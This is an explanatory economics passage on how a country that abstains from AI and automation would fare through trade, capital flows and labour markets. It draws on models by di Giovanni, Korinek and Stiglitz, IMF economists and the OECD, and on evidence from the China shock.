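Samuelson's argument involves only two countries. Di Giovanni and colleagues tested it in a model with 75, using estimates of each country's productivity in 19 manufacturing industries. They compared two ways China might grow. In the balanced scenario, its productivity rises by 14 percent in every industry, the amount it had gained on the world's best producers over the previous decade. In the unbalanced scenario, its average productivity rises by the same amount, but China catches up most where it is weakest, until it is equally far behind the best producers in every industry. Rich countries are strong in the industries where China is weak, so by Samuelson's argument they should lose from the unbalanced growth.

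The other 74 countries gain 0.42 percent on average when China catches up in its weak industries, but only 0.01 percent when its growth is balanced. The United States gains 0.178 percent in the first case and 0.014 percent in the second. Malaysia, Peru and Kazakhstan gain more than 1.5 percent in the first case. Only Switzerland, Nigeria and Norway lose in that case, each by less than 0.1 percent.

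The gain from balanced growth is tiny because Chinese wages rise along with productivity, so Chinese goods hardly become cheaper. The formula from the previous section, m × g / σ, gives about the same result. A country that spends 1 percent of its income on Chinese goods would gain roughly 0.015 percent of its income.

Unbalanced growth helps other countries because it improves China's productivity in industries where few countries are strong. China was already relatively good at making things like clothing, which many countries make well, so further improvement there adds to a supply that is already plentiful. It was weak in computers and in medical and precision instruments, which few countries make well, so progress in these industries gives buyers everywhere more of what was scarce. American computer producers face a new competitor, but the United States as a whole also buys a great many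 computers.

In a simplified version of their model, di Giovanni and colleagues work out which pattern of Chinese productivity would be worst for its trading partners. If wages stay fixed and trade costs nothing, the worst case for two industries A and B is

T₁ᴬ / T₁ᴮ = (sum of Tᵢᴬ × wᵢ^(−θ)) / (sum of Tᵢᴮ × wᵢ^(−θ))

T₁ is China's level of technology in an industry, and the sums run over all the other countries, each with its own technology Tᵢ and wage wᵢ. The exponent θ measures how strongly buyers react to costs. If there is only one other country, the sums have one term each, and the worst case is that China becomes exactly like that country. This is Samuelson's result. With many countries, the worst case is that China becomes like the average of everyone else, and the similarity to any single country matters much less. (With trade costs, a country's own technology gets more weight again,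 because it supplies more of its own market.)

Similarity still matters a little, since the countries that become more like China in the unbalanced scenario tend to gain less. In a separate exercise, di Giovanni and colleagues compare the world of the 2000s with one in which China does not trade. The average country gains 0.13 percent when China trades, but nine countries lose. The largest losses are 0.27 percent in Honduras and 0.21 percent in El Salvador. Most of the nine produce textiles and clothing and compete with China to sell them.

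These results offer only limited reassurance to a country that holds back from automation, because they describe one country growing by 14 percent while the others do not grow. If most large economies automate the same industries within a few years, the other suppliers change too. The rest of the world then acts like one very large partner, and the two-good example applies again.

### Countries that sell only labour or raw materials

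Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, study the countries most at risk of losing from a partner's automation. These countries sell raw materials or low-skilled labour to richer countries and buy consumer goods in return. AI may reduce the richer countries' need for either export.

Take labour first. World output in their model is

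Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital, which includes machines and the skills of educated workers, and L is ordinary labour. Labour earns a share 1 − α of world income. A poor country contributes only labour, in the form of textiles or simple parts, so the wage is also its terms of trade. Automation raises α, which pushes wages up by making the world more productive but also pushes them down by shifting some of labour's tasks to capital.

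Korinek and Stiglitz measure K and L in units such that firms find the new technology worth using when K/L is above 1. For a small step of automation, the labour-exporting country loses if

K/L < e^(1/(1−α))

When capital earns a third of income, K/L has to be above about 4.5 for a further step of automation to raise wages. Suppose automation raises α, capital's share, from one third to one half. If K/L is 2, world output rises by 12 percent but wages fall by 16 percent. If K/L is 20, output rises by 65 percent and wages by 24 percent, because capital was so abundant that the shortage of labour was limiting production. The threshold rises as automation proceeds, reaching 148 when capital's share is 80 percent.

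A country that owns some capital can gain even when wages fall. With K/L at 2 and α at one third, a country loses from a small increase in automation only if it has less than about 44 percent of the world's average capital per worker. A rich country that holds back from automation could therefore still gain, as long as its capital earns the world rate of return, for instance because its residents invest abroad.

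A poor country without capital is in a far worse position, and banning automation at home would not protect it, since foreign factories set the price of its exports. The autarky floor does not help either, because in the model such a country makes only parts for other countries' products and would have nothing to consume without trade. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles to pay for food. If its people already live close to subsistence, a fall in the price of textiles could push them below it.

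The previous section suggested that an exporter of copper or lithium might do very well, provided the automated economy can't find a substitute. Korinek and Stiglitz also model the opposite case, in which AI enables industry to use fewer raw materials and more skilled labour. Output is now L^γ × N^(1−γ), where L stands for skilled labour and N for natural resources. Firms use the new technology if N/L is below 1, and the exporter loses if

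N/L > e^(−1/(1−γ))

If natural resources earn a fifth of world income, the exporter loses unless N/L is below about 0.007, which means the resource is about 150 times scarcer than when the technology first becomes worth using. An oil exporter that buys its food abroad would probably lose a lot. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the effect to differ widely between resources such as oil and rare earth metals.

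Korinek and Stiglitz themselves give a reason to be less pessimistic about wages. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again. Investment continues until the return on capital is back at its long-run level, which depends on how patient savers are, how fast machines wear out and how fast consumption grows. In the example with K/L at 2, capital per worker would eventually rise 2.8-fold. Wages, which had fallen by 16 percent, would end up 42 percent higher than before automation. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run return doesn't change, workers always gain in the end.

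This may take decades, and it fails if the land, energy or minerals needed to build and run machines are in short supply. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if natural resources are scarce enough relative to labour, automation lowers wages even in the long run, because the owners of the resources collect the gains. In the extreme case, machines can replace workers completely. A worker then can't earn more than a machine that does the same job, and all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. An automated economy, as this reference uses the term, is close to this case. A restraining country would share in these gains if it owned resources such as mines or farmland, but not if it had only labour to offer.

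### If AI can make everything a country exports

Services delivered over the internet are the exports most exposed to today's AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) points out that several poor countries had chosen to grow by exporting them. Kenya wants outsourcing to create a million jobs over five years, and Rwanda has been building its internet infrastructure since 2013 to attract similar work. India may lose perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs to AI within three years. Factory work could follow. Bangladesh could lose up to 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years, according to one forecast the article cites, as competitive factories come to need AI-guided cutting machines and other equipment that poor countries struggle to afford. These are forecasts, and the article says it is too early for concrete evidence in manufacturing.

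Exports also have to pay for any AI services the country imports. In an example from Levy Yeyati, 30 percent of spending goes on tradable goods and 40 percent on local services that can use foreign agents. If a fifth of what these services earn starts going to foreign suppliers, the country's output of tradable goods has to rise by 27 percent to keep national income where it was. A fall in export prices raises the requirement further and can reduce the hours of paid work. Keeping out foreign AI services would not prevent that fall in prices.

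Trade doesn't end just because automated economies become better at producing everything the country sells, as the last row of the two-good table illustrates. It would end only if AI made the partner's relative costs the same as the home country's.

That would be an odd coincidence if trade cost nothing, but trade costs make it much more likely. Eaton and Kortum estimate that trade barriers add 45 percent to the cost of goods shipped between the closest countries. Home faces this barrier on both its exports and the imports it gets in return, so trade is worthwhile only if the partner's relative costs differ from home's by a factor of more than 2.1 (1.45 × 1.45). Between the most distant countries, the factor is almost 5. So a country whose exports AI can make nearly as easily as it makes everything else may have little left worth exporting.

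The order in which AI improves also matters. A could be telephone support and B cars. If AI first makes the partner four times as good at telephone support, home falls from 100 to 71. If robots then make the partner four times as good at building cars, the original difference in relative costs returns, and home can rise to 141 by selling telephone support again. But it may not reach 141 if, in the meantime, its call centres have closed, its trained staff have moved on, or it has borrowed heavily to keep importing.

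AI Frontiers suggests that poor countries turn to health care, education and tourism, where AI may help workers more than it replaces them. Of these, only tourism reliably earns foreign money, since most nurses and teachers serve people in their own country. A country that restrains automation but wants cheap machines from abroad would need something to sell in return, such as beach holidays, minerals, or work that foreigners specifically want a person to do.

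## Where capital goes and who inside the country gains

A country can also pay for imports with the income its residents earn on foreign shares, bonds or property. Savers in a country that holds back from automation will want such assets once robots and data centres abroad earn high returns. But this leaves less to invest at home, so the country may produce less while some of its residents earn more.

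### Why savings leave

A furniture maker's machines might earn 4 percent a year after wear and tear, while money invested in an automated economy earns 6 percent. It wouldn't make sense to ship the old saws and lathes abroad, but when they wear out, the owner can buy foreign shares instead of replacing them. If enough firms do this, machines at home become scarce, and the remaining ones eventually earn 6 percent too.

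Economists at the IMF modelled this for rich and poor countries. In Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, an advanced and a developing region differ only in their overall productivity. Firms make a single good with labour, ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, and "robots", which stand for AI and any other machine that can replace a worker. Both regions use robots, so neither is a restraining country, but employers use far fewer of them where wages are low:

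ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^ε

Both ratios compare the advanced region with the developing one, and ε measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages are ten times higher in the advanced region and ε is 3, employers there use a thousand times as many robots per worker. In data on factory robots from 43 countries, the relationship is weaker, and the same wage gap would mean about 45 times as many. The difference is most extreme when the developing country bans robots.

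Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots in both regions over four years. With ε at 3, output in the advanced region eventually rises by about 39 percent. Firms there want more robots, and more buildings and vehicles to go with them, so they offer savers a higher return. Savers in the developing region lend to them, so the developing region's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for a long time. Its GDP falls at first, and its wages fall further than those in the advanced region.

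The fall in the developing region's GDP is temporary because the investment boom in the advanced region ends. Once firms there have all the robots they want, the return on capital drops back to about 4 percent and investment in the developing region recovers. The developing region's output ends up higher than before, but only because it uses the better robots too. By the same logic, a country without robots would only return to its old output.

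Consumption in the developing region also falls at first, then rises above what the region produces, because its residents now collect interest from abroad. When Alonso and colleagues stop capital from crossing borders, the developing region avoids most of the slump but loses almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

In a variant of the model with two goods and two kinds of workers, the developing region's GDP can fall permanently. Robots replace only unskilled workers, who make up 98 percent of the workforce in the developing region and 70 percent in the advanced one. The developing region makes only the good that needs more unskilled labour. Robots lower the price of that good and so the return on investing in its production. If robots replace workers easily enough, output never recovers. Alonso and colleagues note that the good's price would rise if robots replaced skilled workers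 instead, and AI that does office work may be closer to that case.

AI investment already appears to be attracting foreign savings. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of $10.3 trillion for AI infrastructure investment through 2032. In the second quarter of 2026, foreigners bought $425.6 billion more in US shares and investment funds than they sold, the most in data going back to 1999 (Peck, 2026, *Foreign investors are loving the U.S. stock market*). IMF economists Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026) attribute the rise in real interest rates around the world since 2023 partly to US government deficits and technology investment.

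Record share purchases don't prove that other countries are investing less at home. Foreigners may be selling American bonds to buy American shares, and Americans invest abroad too. The effect on the capital stock elsewhere depends on how much the United States borrows on balance, and that has not clearly risen because of AI. Allen and colleagues find that the US current account deficit, which measures this borrowing, narrowed a little in 2025 because the government saved more and other kinds of investment fell. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also concluded that the AI boom had not materially widened the deficit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Fed says AI boom has yet to widen US current account deficit* (2026).

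### Output at home and income from abroad

National income is GDP plus what residents earn on foreign assets, minus what foreigners earn on assets in the country, so GDP and national income can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a country that holds back from automation produces 100 a year, with two thirds going to workers and one third to the owners of capital. As in the model of Alonso and colleagues, capital loses 5 percent of its value each year and earns 4 percent after subtracting that loss, so the capital stock is worth 370. The return abroad then rises to 6 percent and stays there. Owners let the capital stock at home shrink by 26 percent, which takes about six years if they replace nothing. Output and wages both fall by 9.5 percent.

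The change in national income depends on how much wealth residents own. The table leaves out any gain from cheaper imports, and income is net of depreciation.

| Residents' wealth | Change in GDP | National income before | National income after | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 (half the original capital stock) | −9.5% | 74.1 | 71.4 | −3.6% |
| 370 (all of it) | −9.5% | 81.5 | 82.5 | +1.3% |
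| 741 (all of it, and as much again abroad) | −9.5% | 96.3 | 104.7 | +8.8% |

In the middle row, residents start out owning all the capital in the country and nothing abroad, then move about a quarter of their wealth to the automated economy. The country as a whole gains slightly, but wages fall from 66.7 to 60.3 while income from wealth rises from 14.8 to 22.2. A worker who owns nothing is worse off unless the automated economy's goods become cheap enough to make up for the lower wage.

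The damage to output could be much greater if the automated economy kept growing fast. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, savers are content to hold assets when

1 + interest rate = (1 + growth of consumption) / 0.96

With no growth, this gives the usual interest rate of 4 percent. If consumption grew by 18 percent a year, Coefficient Giving's rate for full automation, the interest rate would be about 23 percent. Output in the country that holds back from automation would then fall by about 43 percent and stay low for as long as the boom lasted.

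That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that machines cost as much as before. A country that holds back from automation can still import ordinary equipment from automated factories, and cheaper equipment needs to earn less to be worth buying. An 18 percent fall in the price of equipment would offset an interest rate of 6 percent rather than 4. Cheaper imports help less with buildings and roads, which people have to construct on site.

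Shares in automated firms could bring in far more than interest. In the two-country model with σ at 5, a tenfold expansion would raise home's real income by 73 percent instead of 38 percent if home held a claim to 5 percent of the partner's income from the start. With a hundredfold expansion, home's real income would rise sixfold instead of roughly doubling, so the stake would add more than cheap imports do.

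But residents must buy the stake before other investors expect the boom, because after that the share price will already reflect it. They must also be able to keep the stake. The automated economy's government could tax foreign shareholders or seize their shares, and political rivalry makes foreign assets costlier to hold. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models such barriers. In the model, losses grow faster than the political distance between countries, and they are largest for economies behind in AI and for households with little wealth. Economies behind in AI lose partly because they need foreign capital to catch up. A country that holds back from automation isn't trying to catch up, but its savers would still pay more to hold assets abroad.

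Higher interest rates also affect people who never invest abroad. A family with a new mortgage pays more each month, while a retired couple with savings earns more. If the government owes as much as the country produces in a year, a rise of two percentage points eventually adds 2 percent of GDP to its annual interest bill. Taxpayers pay that extra interest to savers in the same country if residents hold the debt, but the money goes abroad if foreigners hold it.

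### Skilled workers and land

Alonso and colleagues assume that workers stay where they are. But an engineer or surgeon can move, and may want to if an automated economy still needs such skills and pays more for them. In the version of the model with skilled workers, 35 percent of income goes to capital, 30 percent to skilled workers, and the rest to unskilled workers and robots. If a tenth of the skilled workers leave a country that has no robots, output and unskilled wages both fall by 4.7 percent once investment adjusts. The skilled workers who stay earn 5.8 percent more because they are scarcer.

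The emigrants presumably gain, and they may send money home, but the state loses their taxes after paying for their schooling. If machines take over most work in the automated economy, people there who want a job might also move the other way, to a country that still needs human workers.

Land can't leave, but its owners can sell it to foreigners. Its price is roughly the yearly rent divided by the gap between the interest rate and the expected growth rate of rents. If rents aren't expected to grow, a plot that earns 4 a year is worth 100 at an interest rate of 4 percent and about 67 at 6 percent. If buyers expect rich foreigners to push rents up by 2 percent a year, the plot is worth 100 even at 6 percent.

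A sale at that price doesn't make the country poorer, since the seller gets 100 to invest elsewhere. The risk is selling too early. If automation makes nearly everything abundant except land, a beach or vineyard could become far more valuable than anyone expects today, and the foreign buyer would get the increase. Rising prices hurt families that rent or hope to buy a home, whoever owns the land. The government could let foreigners lease land but not buy it, or tax land values and share the proceeds.

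### What Chinese imports did to American workers

The best evidence on how unevenly cheap imports affect people comes from American trade with China. Chinese goods rose from 0.6 percent of US spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied how this affected different parts of the country. They divided it into commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, and calculated how much Chinese competition each zone faced based on the industries it had at the start. Towns that made furniture or toys faced far more competition than towns that made products China barely exported.

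Americans may also have bought more Chinese goods because they were spending more overall, which would distort the comparison. So Autor and colleagues used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing strength as an exporter.

They then compared a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2007, manufacturing employment fell by 4.5 percent more in the more exposed zone. The share of people with a job fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and average weekly earnings by an extra 0.8 percent. Few people moved away. Federal disability payments per head rose by more than thirty times as many dollars as payments from the programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

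This method compares places with each other, so it can't show whether the United States as a whole gained or lost. Autor and colleagues attribute a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition, but their estimate assumes that the least exposed places were unaffected. AEI, an American think tank, published a critique arguing that the damage to manufacturing employment was much smaller than people believe, and that there may even have been a gain. The critique disputes the national total more than the finding that some places did much worse than others.

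In *Slicing the Pie*, Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi (2021) estimated both the total gain from trade and its distribution. They extended Eaton and Kortum's model to include many industries and workers who are better at some kinds of work than others. A good machinist might be a poor nurse, so a worker who changes industry may earn less. The researchers used changes in earnings in American commuting zones to estimate how much workers lose by switching. Then, in the model, they raised China's productivity in each industry by enough to explain the growth in its sales to the United States between 2000 and 2007.

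American real income rises by 0.22 percent in this simulation. The average gain across commuting zones is 0.27 percent, but results range from a loss of 1.42 percent to a gain of 1.64 percent. The zones that lose have 15.9 percent of the population, and many are in southern Appalachia. These figures include the benefit of cheaper goods, but they are averages for whole zones, so a laid-off machinist may lose far more than 1.42 percent, even in a zone that gains.

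How easily workers can change industries has little effect on the national gain, which stays between 0.20 and 0.24 percent whatever Galle and colleagues assume. It has a large effect on how gains and losses are spread across zones. If workers' skills transfer twice as well as in the main estimate, the worst loss shrinks to 0.90 percent, and if skills transfer perfectly, every zone gains 0.20 percent.

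The losses also lasted. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that income per head and the share of people with jobs were still lower in exposed zones in 2019, nine years after Chinese competition had levelled off. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers through tax and employment records. After 2010, exposed zones gained more jobs in services than they had lost in factories, but most of the new jobs paid less, and they went mainly to young adults and immigrants. Former factory workers became less likely to take a job elsewhere in the country and never fully made up their lost earnings.

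A country that holds back from automation might replace lost jobs more easily than the United States did when Chinese imports grew. The United States was borrowing heavily at the time, so it bought much more from abroad without selling correspondingly more. A country whose savers lend to the automated economy sells more abroad than it buys, and the extra exports can employ some of the people who lose their jobs. Germany and Switzerland sold much more to China and lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain. The lending country's export jobs may not last, because once it lives partly on income from abroad, it can import more than it exports, and its factories lose business.

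The change in trade could also be far bigger than the one that caused so much trouble in American factory towns. In the two-country model with trade costs, a tenfold expansion of the partner economy raises the share of income that the home country spends on imports from 20 to 47 percent. The average gain would also be much larger.

### Tariffs, compensation or adoption

A ban on automated production at home can't protect a furniture factory from automated competitors abroad. If imports force the factory to close, its workers and owners may ask the government for help, and what they ask for strongly affects whether the country keeps holding back from automation.

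They might want a tariff on furniture from automated factories. The country could still refuse to automate, but if other industries won the same protection, it would lose much of its gain from cheap imports. Tariffs also may not bring the jobs back. In their 2025 study, Autor and colleagues review recent research and find little support for tariffs as a remedy for regional joblessness.

By compensating workers, the country could keep both its ban and its cheap imports. In the middle row of the earlier table, workers lose 6.4 and the owners of wealth gain 7.4, so replacing the lost wages would take a tax of 86 percent on the owners' gain. That rate is very high, and wealth is hard to tax once people have moved it abroad. Cheaper imports would reduce the sum needed. The American record isn't encouraging, because the programme for displaced workers paid out little compared with disability insurance.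 Aid for hard-hit regions might work better in the right conditions, but Autor and colleagues note that few studies have tested it as a response to foreign competition.

Workers might also demand limits on investing abroad, so that owners replace their machines at home. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, such limits prevent most of the slump, but the country loses the later income from foreign assets. That loss would be large for savers and small for workers without savings.

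Only a demand to allow automation directly threatens the ban. That demand is most likely to come from the factory's owner, who could use robots to become competitive again. The workers have mixed interests, because automation might save the firm and a few of its jobs while eliminating the rest. Investors who already own shares in foreign robot makers may not care much either way, since they earn a return on automation even if it is banned at home.

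## What models of AI adoption estimate for a country that abstains

Public pressure on a government to lift a ban on automation depends partly on how much income the ban costs people. The most direct estimate comes from the OECD study by Filippucci and colleagues, who modeled world trade with every country adopting AI over the next ten years, then reran the model for each country in turn with AI removed from that country alone. In the model, the typical country that abstains still gets richer, but by so little that its residents would hardly notice.

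### How the OECD model works

For each industry in each country, Filippucci and colleagues multiply three numbers:

productivity gain over ten years = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

The 30 percent gain per task is the average from the three experiments with the most precise results. Gains in individual experiments ranged from 14 percent in customer service to 56 percent in programming.

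A task counts as exposed if AI can make it at least 50 percent faster. In the central scenario, which includes tasks for which a 2023 language model would need extra software, 30 to 60 percent of a country's tasks are exposed. Countries with many banks, software companies and consultancies are near the top of that range.

Adoption means regular use of AI in a firm's main business, so the starting figures are low. In 2024 about 4 percent of firms in the average OECD country used AI this way, compared with 7 percent in Ireland and 0.2 percent in Mexico. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, as with earlier technologies. In their central scenario, AI spreads as fast as computers and the internet did and reaches 40 percent of American firms after ten years. If it spread as slowly as electricity, the average gain would be about 40 percent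 smaller, and if it spread as fast as mobile phones, about 50 percent larger.

In an industry where half the tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity would rise by 6 percent (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). The estimates range from about 1 percent in farming and fishing to more than 10 percent in finance and IT services.

These gains then go into a trade model with 76 countries, a group for the rest of the world, and 45 industries. The model uses OECD tables of what each industry bought from every other in 2019. A Turkish carmaker, for example, can hardly replace steel with plastic, but it can switch fairly easily between steel from Turkey, China and the United States. The model assumes that everyone has a job and that workers can change industries within a country, while machines and buildings stay where they are.

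Filippucci and colleagues split the change in a country's real income into three parts:

change in real income = domestic contribution + foreign contribution + allocation effect

The domestic contribution is the saving to residents from higher productivity in their own country, and the foreign contribution is the saving from higher productivity abroad. To calculate both, the researchers multiply each industry's productivity gain by the share of residents' spending that depends on that industry, directly or indirectly. For example, if Chinese steel goes into a Turkish car that a German family buys, higher productivity in Chinese steelworks adds to Germany's foreign contribution.

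The allocation effect is the change in income when buyers switch suppliers. For a country that abstains, it is the competitiveness loss. The effect would be zero if everyone kept spending the same share of their income on each product. In the two-country model, this happens when σ is 1, and the loss grows as buyers become more willing to switch.

### What happens to the country that abstains

When every country adopts AI, the estimated gain in annual growth ranges from 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top of that range, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in several Central and Eastern European countries and more than half in some Latin American ones.

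If a country abstains while all others adopt AI, it loses the domestic contribution and keeps the whole foreign contribution, but its producers face cheaper competitors abroad and at home. In the median OECD country, the competitiveness loss cancels almost all of the saving on imports, and income grows only about 0.03 percentage points a year faster than it would if no country adopted AI. After ten years, someone who would have earned €40,000 a year has the equivalent of about €120 a year more.

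Openness to trade doesn't protect a country from this. Ireland and Luxembourg import large amounts of the services that AI makes cheaper, and their foreign contributions are among the largest, at around 3 to 4 percent of income over the decade. But when they abstain, Ireland gains 0.14 percentage points a year and Luxembourg only 0.03, which means Ireland keeps somewhat more than a third of its saving on imports and Luxembourg about a tenth. The difference probably comes from their exports. The five industries most exposed to AI, which include finance and IT services, make up about three quarters of Luxembourg's exports and 40 percent of Ireland's.

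The United Kingdom, which specialises in finance, and Israel, which specialises in IT services, also face a competitiveness loss of about 0.2 percentage points a year, roughly a quarter of what they would gain by adopting AI along with everyone else.

Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia also lose a lot of competitiveness, but for a different reason. AI does little for mining and oil production, but buyers switch readily between one country's oil and another's, so even a small cost advantage elsewhere forces an abstaining exporter to cut its price. The earlier result, that an exporter of copper or lithium might do very well, depends on how hard it is to replace the material itself. An automated economy may find copper hard to replace with another material but still switch easily between countries that supply it. An abstaining exporter can therefore count on scarcity only if it supplies much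 of the world's total or its rivals can't produce more.

### Whether any country ends up poorer

Filippucci and colleagues don't name any country that loses income overall when it abstains. They call the gains modest and say that in most countries the loss of competitiveness is smaller than the saving on imports. But the median gain is 0.03, so half of OECD countries gain that much or less, and some may gain nothing or lose slightly. The model doesn't rule out a loss, because it includes countries that compete to sell similar goods. In Samuelson's example, a partner's progress made the home country poorer through this kind of competition.

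Filippucci and colleagues also checked whether trade statistics miss part of the gain. When a French company buys software from Microsoft France, the statistics count the purchase as domestic, although much of the value comes from the United States. The researchers corrected for these hidden imports with an estimate that is probably too high. In the five countries where the correction matters most, including Ireland and the United Kingdom, it raises the gain from foreign AI alone from 0–14 percent of the full gain from adoption to 4–20 percent.

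The study suggests that for most countries, abstaining would leave income almost the same as in a world without AI. Nearly all they would lose is the extra income they could have gained by adopting it. The United Kingdom, for example, would forgo most of an extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year.

### When a whole region abstains

Filippucci and colleagues remove AI from one country at a time, so if Austria abstains, it can still buy cheaper German goods but also has to compete with German firms that use AI. Both effects would disappear if the whole European Union abstained.

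In Yıldırım's scenarios (2026, in *AI and Trade*), the EU's share of world income falls by 2.5 to 4.1 percent over ten years if the EU adopts AI slowly or not at all while others adopt it at the central pace. A fall of that size would take an economy with 18 percent of world income to a little over 17 percent. The EU's share stays about the same if everyone adopts at the same speed.

Yıldırım concludes that cheaper imports would not make up for Europe's loss of competitiveness. A fall in Europe's share of world income doesn't imply that Europeans would become poorer, however. If world income rose by a little over 4 percent, a 4.1 percent fall in Europe's share would leave its income roughly unchanged. Yıldırım also points out that Europe's slow adoption is partly a choice to protect safety and privacy, and asks whether the benefits of regulation are worth the lost growth. The model can't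 be used to answer that, because it doesn't include the value of safety or privacy.

### Learning from suppliers

Trade can also spread the technology itself. A shop that buys from a warehouse run with AI may start using similar software for its own stock. To model this, Filippucci and colleagues raise an industry's adoption rate when it buys inputs from countries where adoption is higher. The increase grows with the amount the industry buys and the difference in adoption.

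Filippucci and colleagues tried two strengths for this effect. The first, based on how ideas have spread between countries through patents, made little difference. The second is about six times as strong, and it triples Mexico's gain from AI because Mexico buys so much from the United States. It raises the gains of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia by 40 to 90 percent, and those of Greece and several Central and Eastern European countries by 30 to 40 percent. The second strength has no direct evidence behind it. The researchers chose it so that adoption in Latin America would rise as much as in the European countries that gain least.

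This effect works entirely by raising adoption at home, so a country that enforces a ban gains nothing from it. The country gives up a larger gain as a result, and the ban becomes harder to enforce if imported machines and software need AI to work properly.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The 0.03 figure depends heavily on how easily buyers switch between suppliers (σ). Filippucci and colleagues say that σ hardly matters when every country adopts AI, because relative prices then change little. It matters much more when one country abstains. Other values of σ would change the size of the gain but, in their view, not the general conclusion. Estimates of σ differ so widely that a gain a few times larger would not be surprising.

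Several other assumptions affect the result:

- Machines and buildings can't move to another industry. Over ten years many of them wear out, and their owners can invest elsewhere, so the model probably overstates the loss in industries that AI hits hard.
- Everyone who loses a job finds another. The experience of American factory towns suggests that this is too optimistic.
- Firms that use AI pass the savings on to their customers. If a few AI companies charged high prices, foreign goods would become less cheap.
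- The trade tables are from 2019. Trade in digital services has probably grown since then, while new tariffs have reduced other trade.

The adjustment for investment is especially doubtful for a country that abstains. The trade model has no saving or investment, so Filippucci and colleagues multiply its results by 1.5 to allow for the extra machines and buildings that usually come with higher productivity. But productivity in the abstaining country doesn't rise, and its savers may prefer to invest abroad. If the 0.03 includes this adjustment, the trade model alone gives 0.02. The model also omits income from foreign assets, which could make some residents much richer.

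The study's biggest limitation is that it covers a fairly mild form of AI. It leaves out robots, and an industry whose productivity rises by 10 percent in ten years still relies mostly on human workers.

The OECD study is good evidence about a country that does without today's office software for ten years, but it provides little evidence about one that holds back from full automation. Multiplying its result by a larger number doesn't solve this. In the two-country model with trade costs and σ at 5, a 1 percent expansion of the partner raises home's income by about 0.027 percent. If every further 1 percent did the same, a hundredfold expansion would raise home's income by 13 percent. In the model it rises by 41 percent, because home buys more and more from the partner as the partner's goods get cheaper. But an automated economy might learn to make everything the abstaining country sells,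 and then the gain could be smaller than multiplying would suggest, or even a loss.

### Models in which some countries adopt slowly

Other institutions have mostly modelled countries that fall behind in AI because they lack money, skills or access to technology. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) compares four scenarios up to 2040. The scenarios differ in how far less-prepared economies catch up, according to the WTO working paper that sets out the simulations (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025). *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an IMF model of the world economy to study what happens if poorer countries have limited access to AI. Only the top two rows of the table include a country or region that doesn't adopt AI.

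| Study | Who falls behind, and how | Result for them | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues | one country doesn't adopt | income up 0.3% in ten years (median OECD country) | up about 1% to 10% if all adopt |
| Yıldırım | the EU adopts slowly or not at all | share of world income down 2.5% to 4.1% in ten years | share stable if all adopt at the same pace |
| WTO | low-income countries don't catch up in digital technology | income up 8% by 2040 | up 15% with better infrastructure and wide adoption |
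| Cerutti and colleagues | emerging economies except China, and low-income countries, get half the productivity gain | GDP about 1 percentage point lower after ten years than with full access | with full access, up 2.7% in low-income countries and 5.4% in the United States |
| Coefficient Giving | developing countries automate ten years late | a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay, after 25 years | no trade in the model |

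The WTO's 8 percent figure combines the benefits of trade with low-income countries' own productivity gains, because those countries do adopt AI in that scenario, only less than others. It therefore doesn't measure what a country would gain without adopting AI. The WTO model also assumes that AI makes trade cheaper, for instance by translating documents and speeding up customs checks. World trade is 34 to 37 percent higher than it would be without AI. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to cheaper trade, the growth of AI services that firms can sell across borders, and fast productivity growth in industries that trade a lot. An abstaining country would share in the savings on trade costs as long as its partners' ports and shipping companies used AI, but it would export few of the new services.

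Extrapolating from the IMF results gives a rough guess about abstention. With full access to AI, GDP in most emerging and low-income regions rises by about 3 percent in ten years. Halving their productivity gain reduces that rise by about 1 percentage point. If removing the other half reduced it by another point, these regions would still gain around 1 percent with no AI of their own. That is about three times the OECD median, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the IMF figure is for GDP and the OECD figure is for real income.

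Still, there is good reason to expect a higher figure from the IMF model. Cerutti and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between countries (σ) at 1.5 for most goods and at 0.6 for the goods and services most exposed to AI. Under the two-country formula, a country keeps two thirds of its saving on imports when σ is 1.5, but only one fifth when σ is 5. When σ is below 1, the prices of its own products rise as foreign ones become plentiful. The OECD model uses higher values, which Filippucci and colleagues took from studies of tariff changes. Much of the disagreement about what an abstaining country would gain may therefore come from the old disagreement about σ.

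Cerutti and colleagues also find that AI would make the US dollar slightly weaker. AI makes American schools, hospitals and other local services more productive, but foreigners can't import most of these services. Wages rise across the American economy, including in export industries that AI helps less, and the dollar has to fall for those industries to stay competitive. Americans then export more relative to what they import, even though they are investing heavily in AI. In Alonso and colleagues' model, by contrast, the advanced region borrows from the developing one. The two models, both built by IMF economists, thus differ on whether AI would draw savings out of countries that lag behind.

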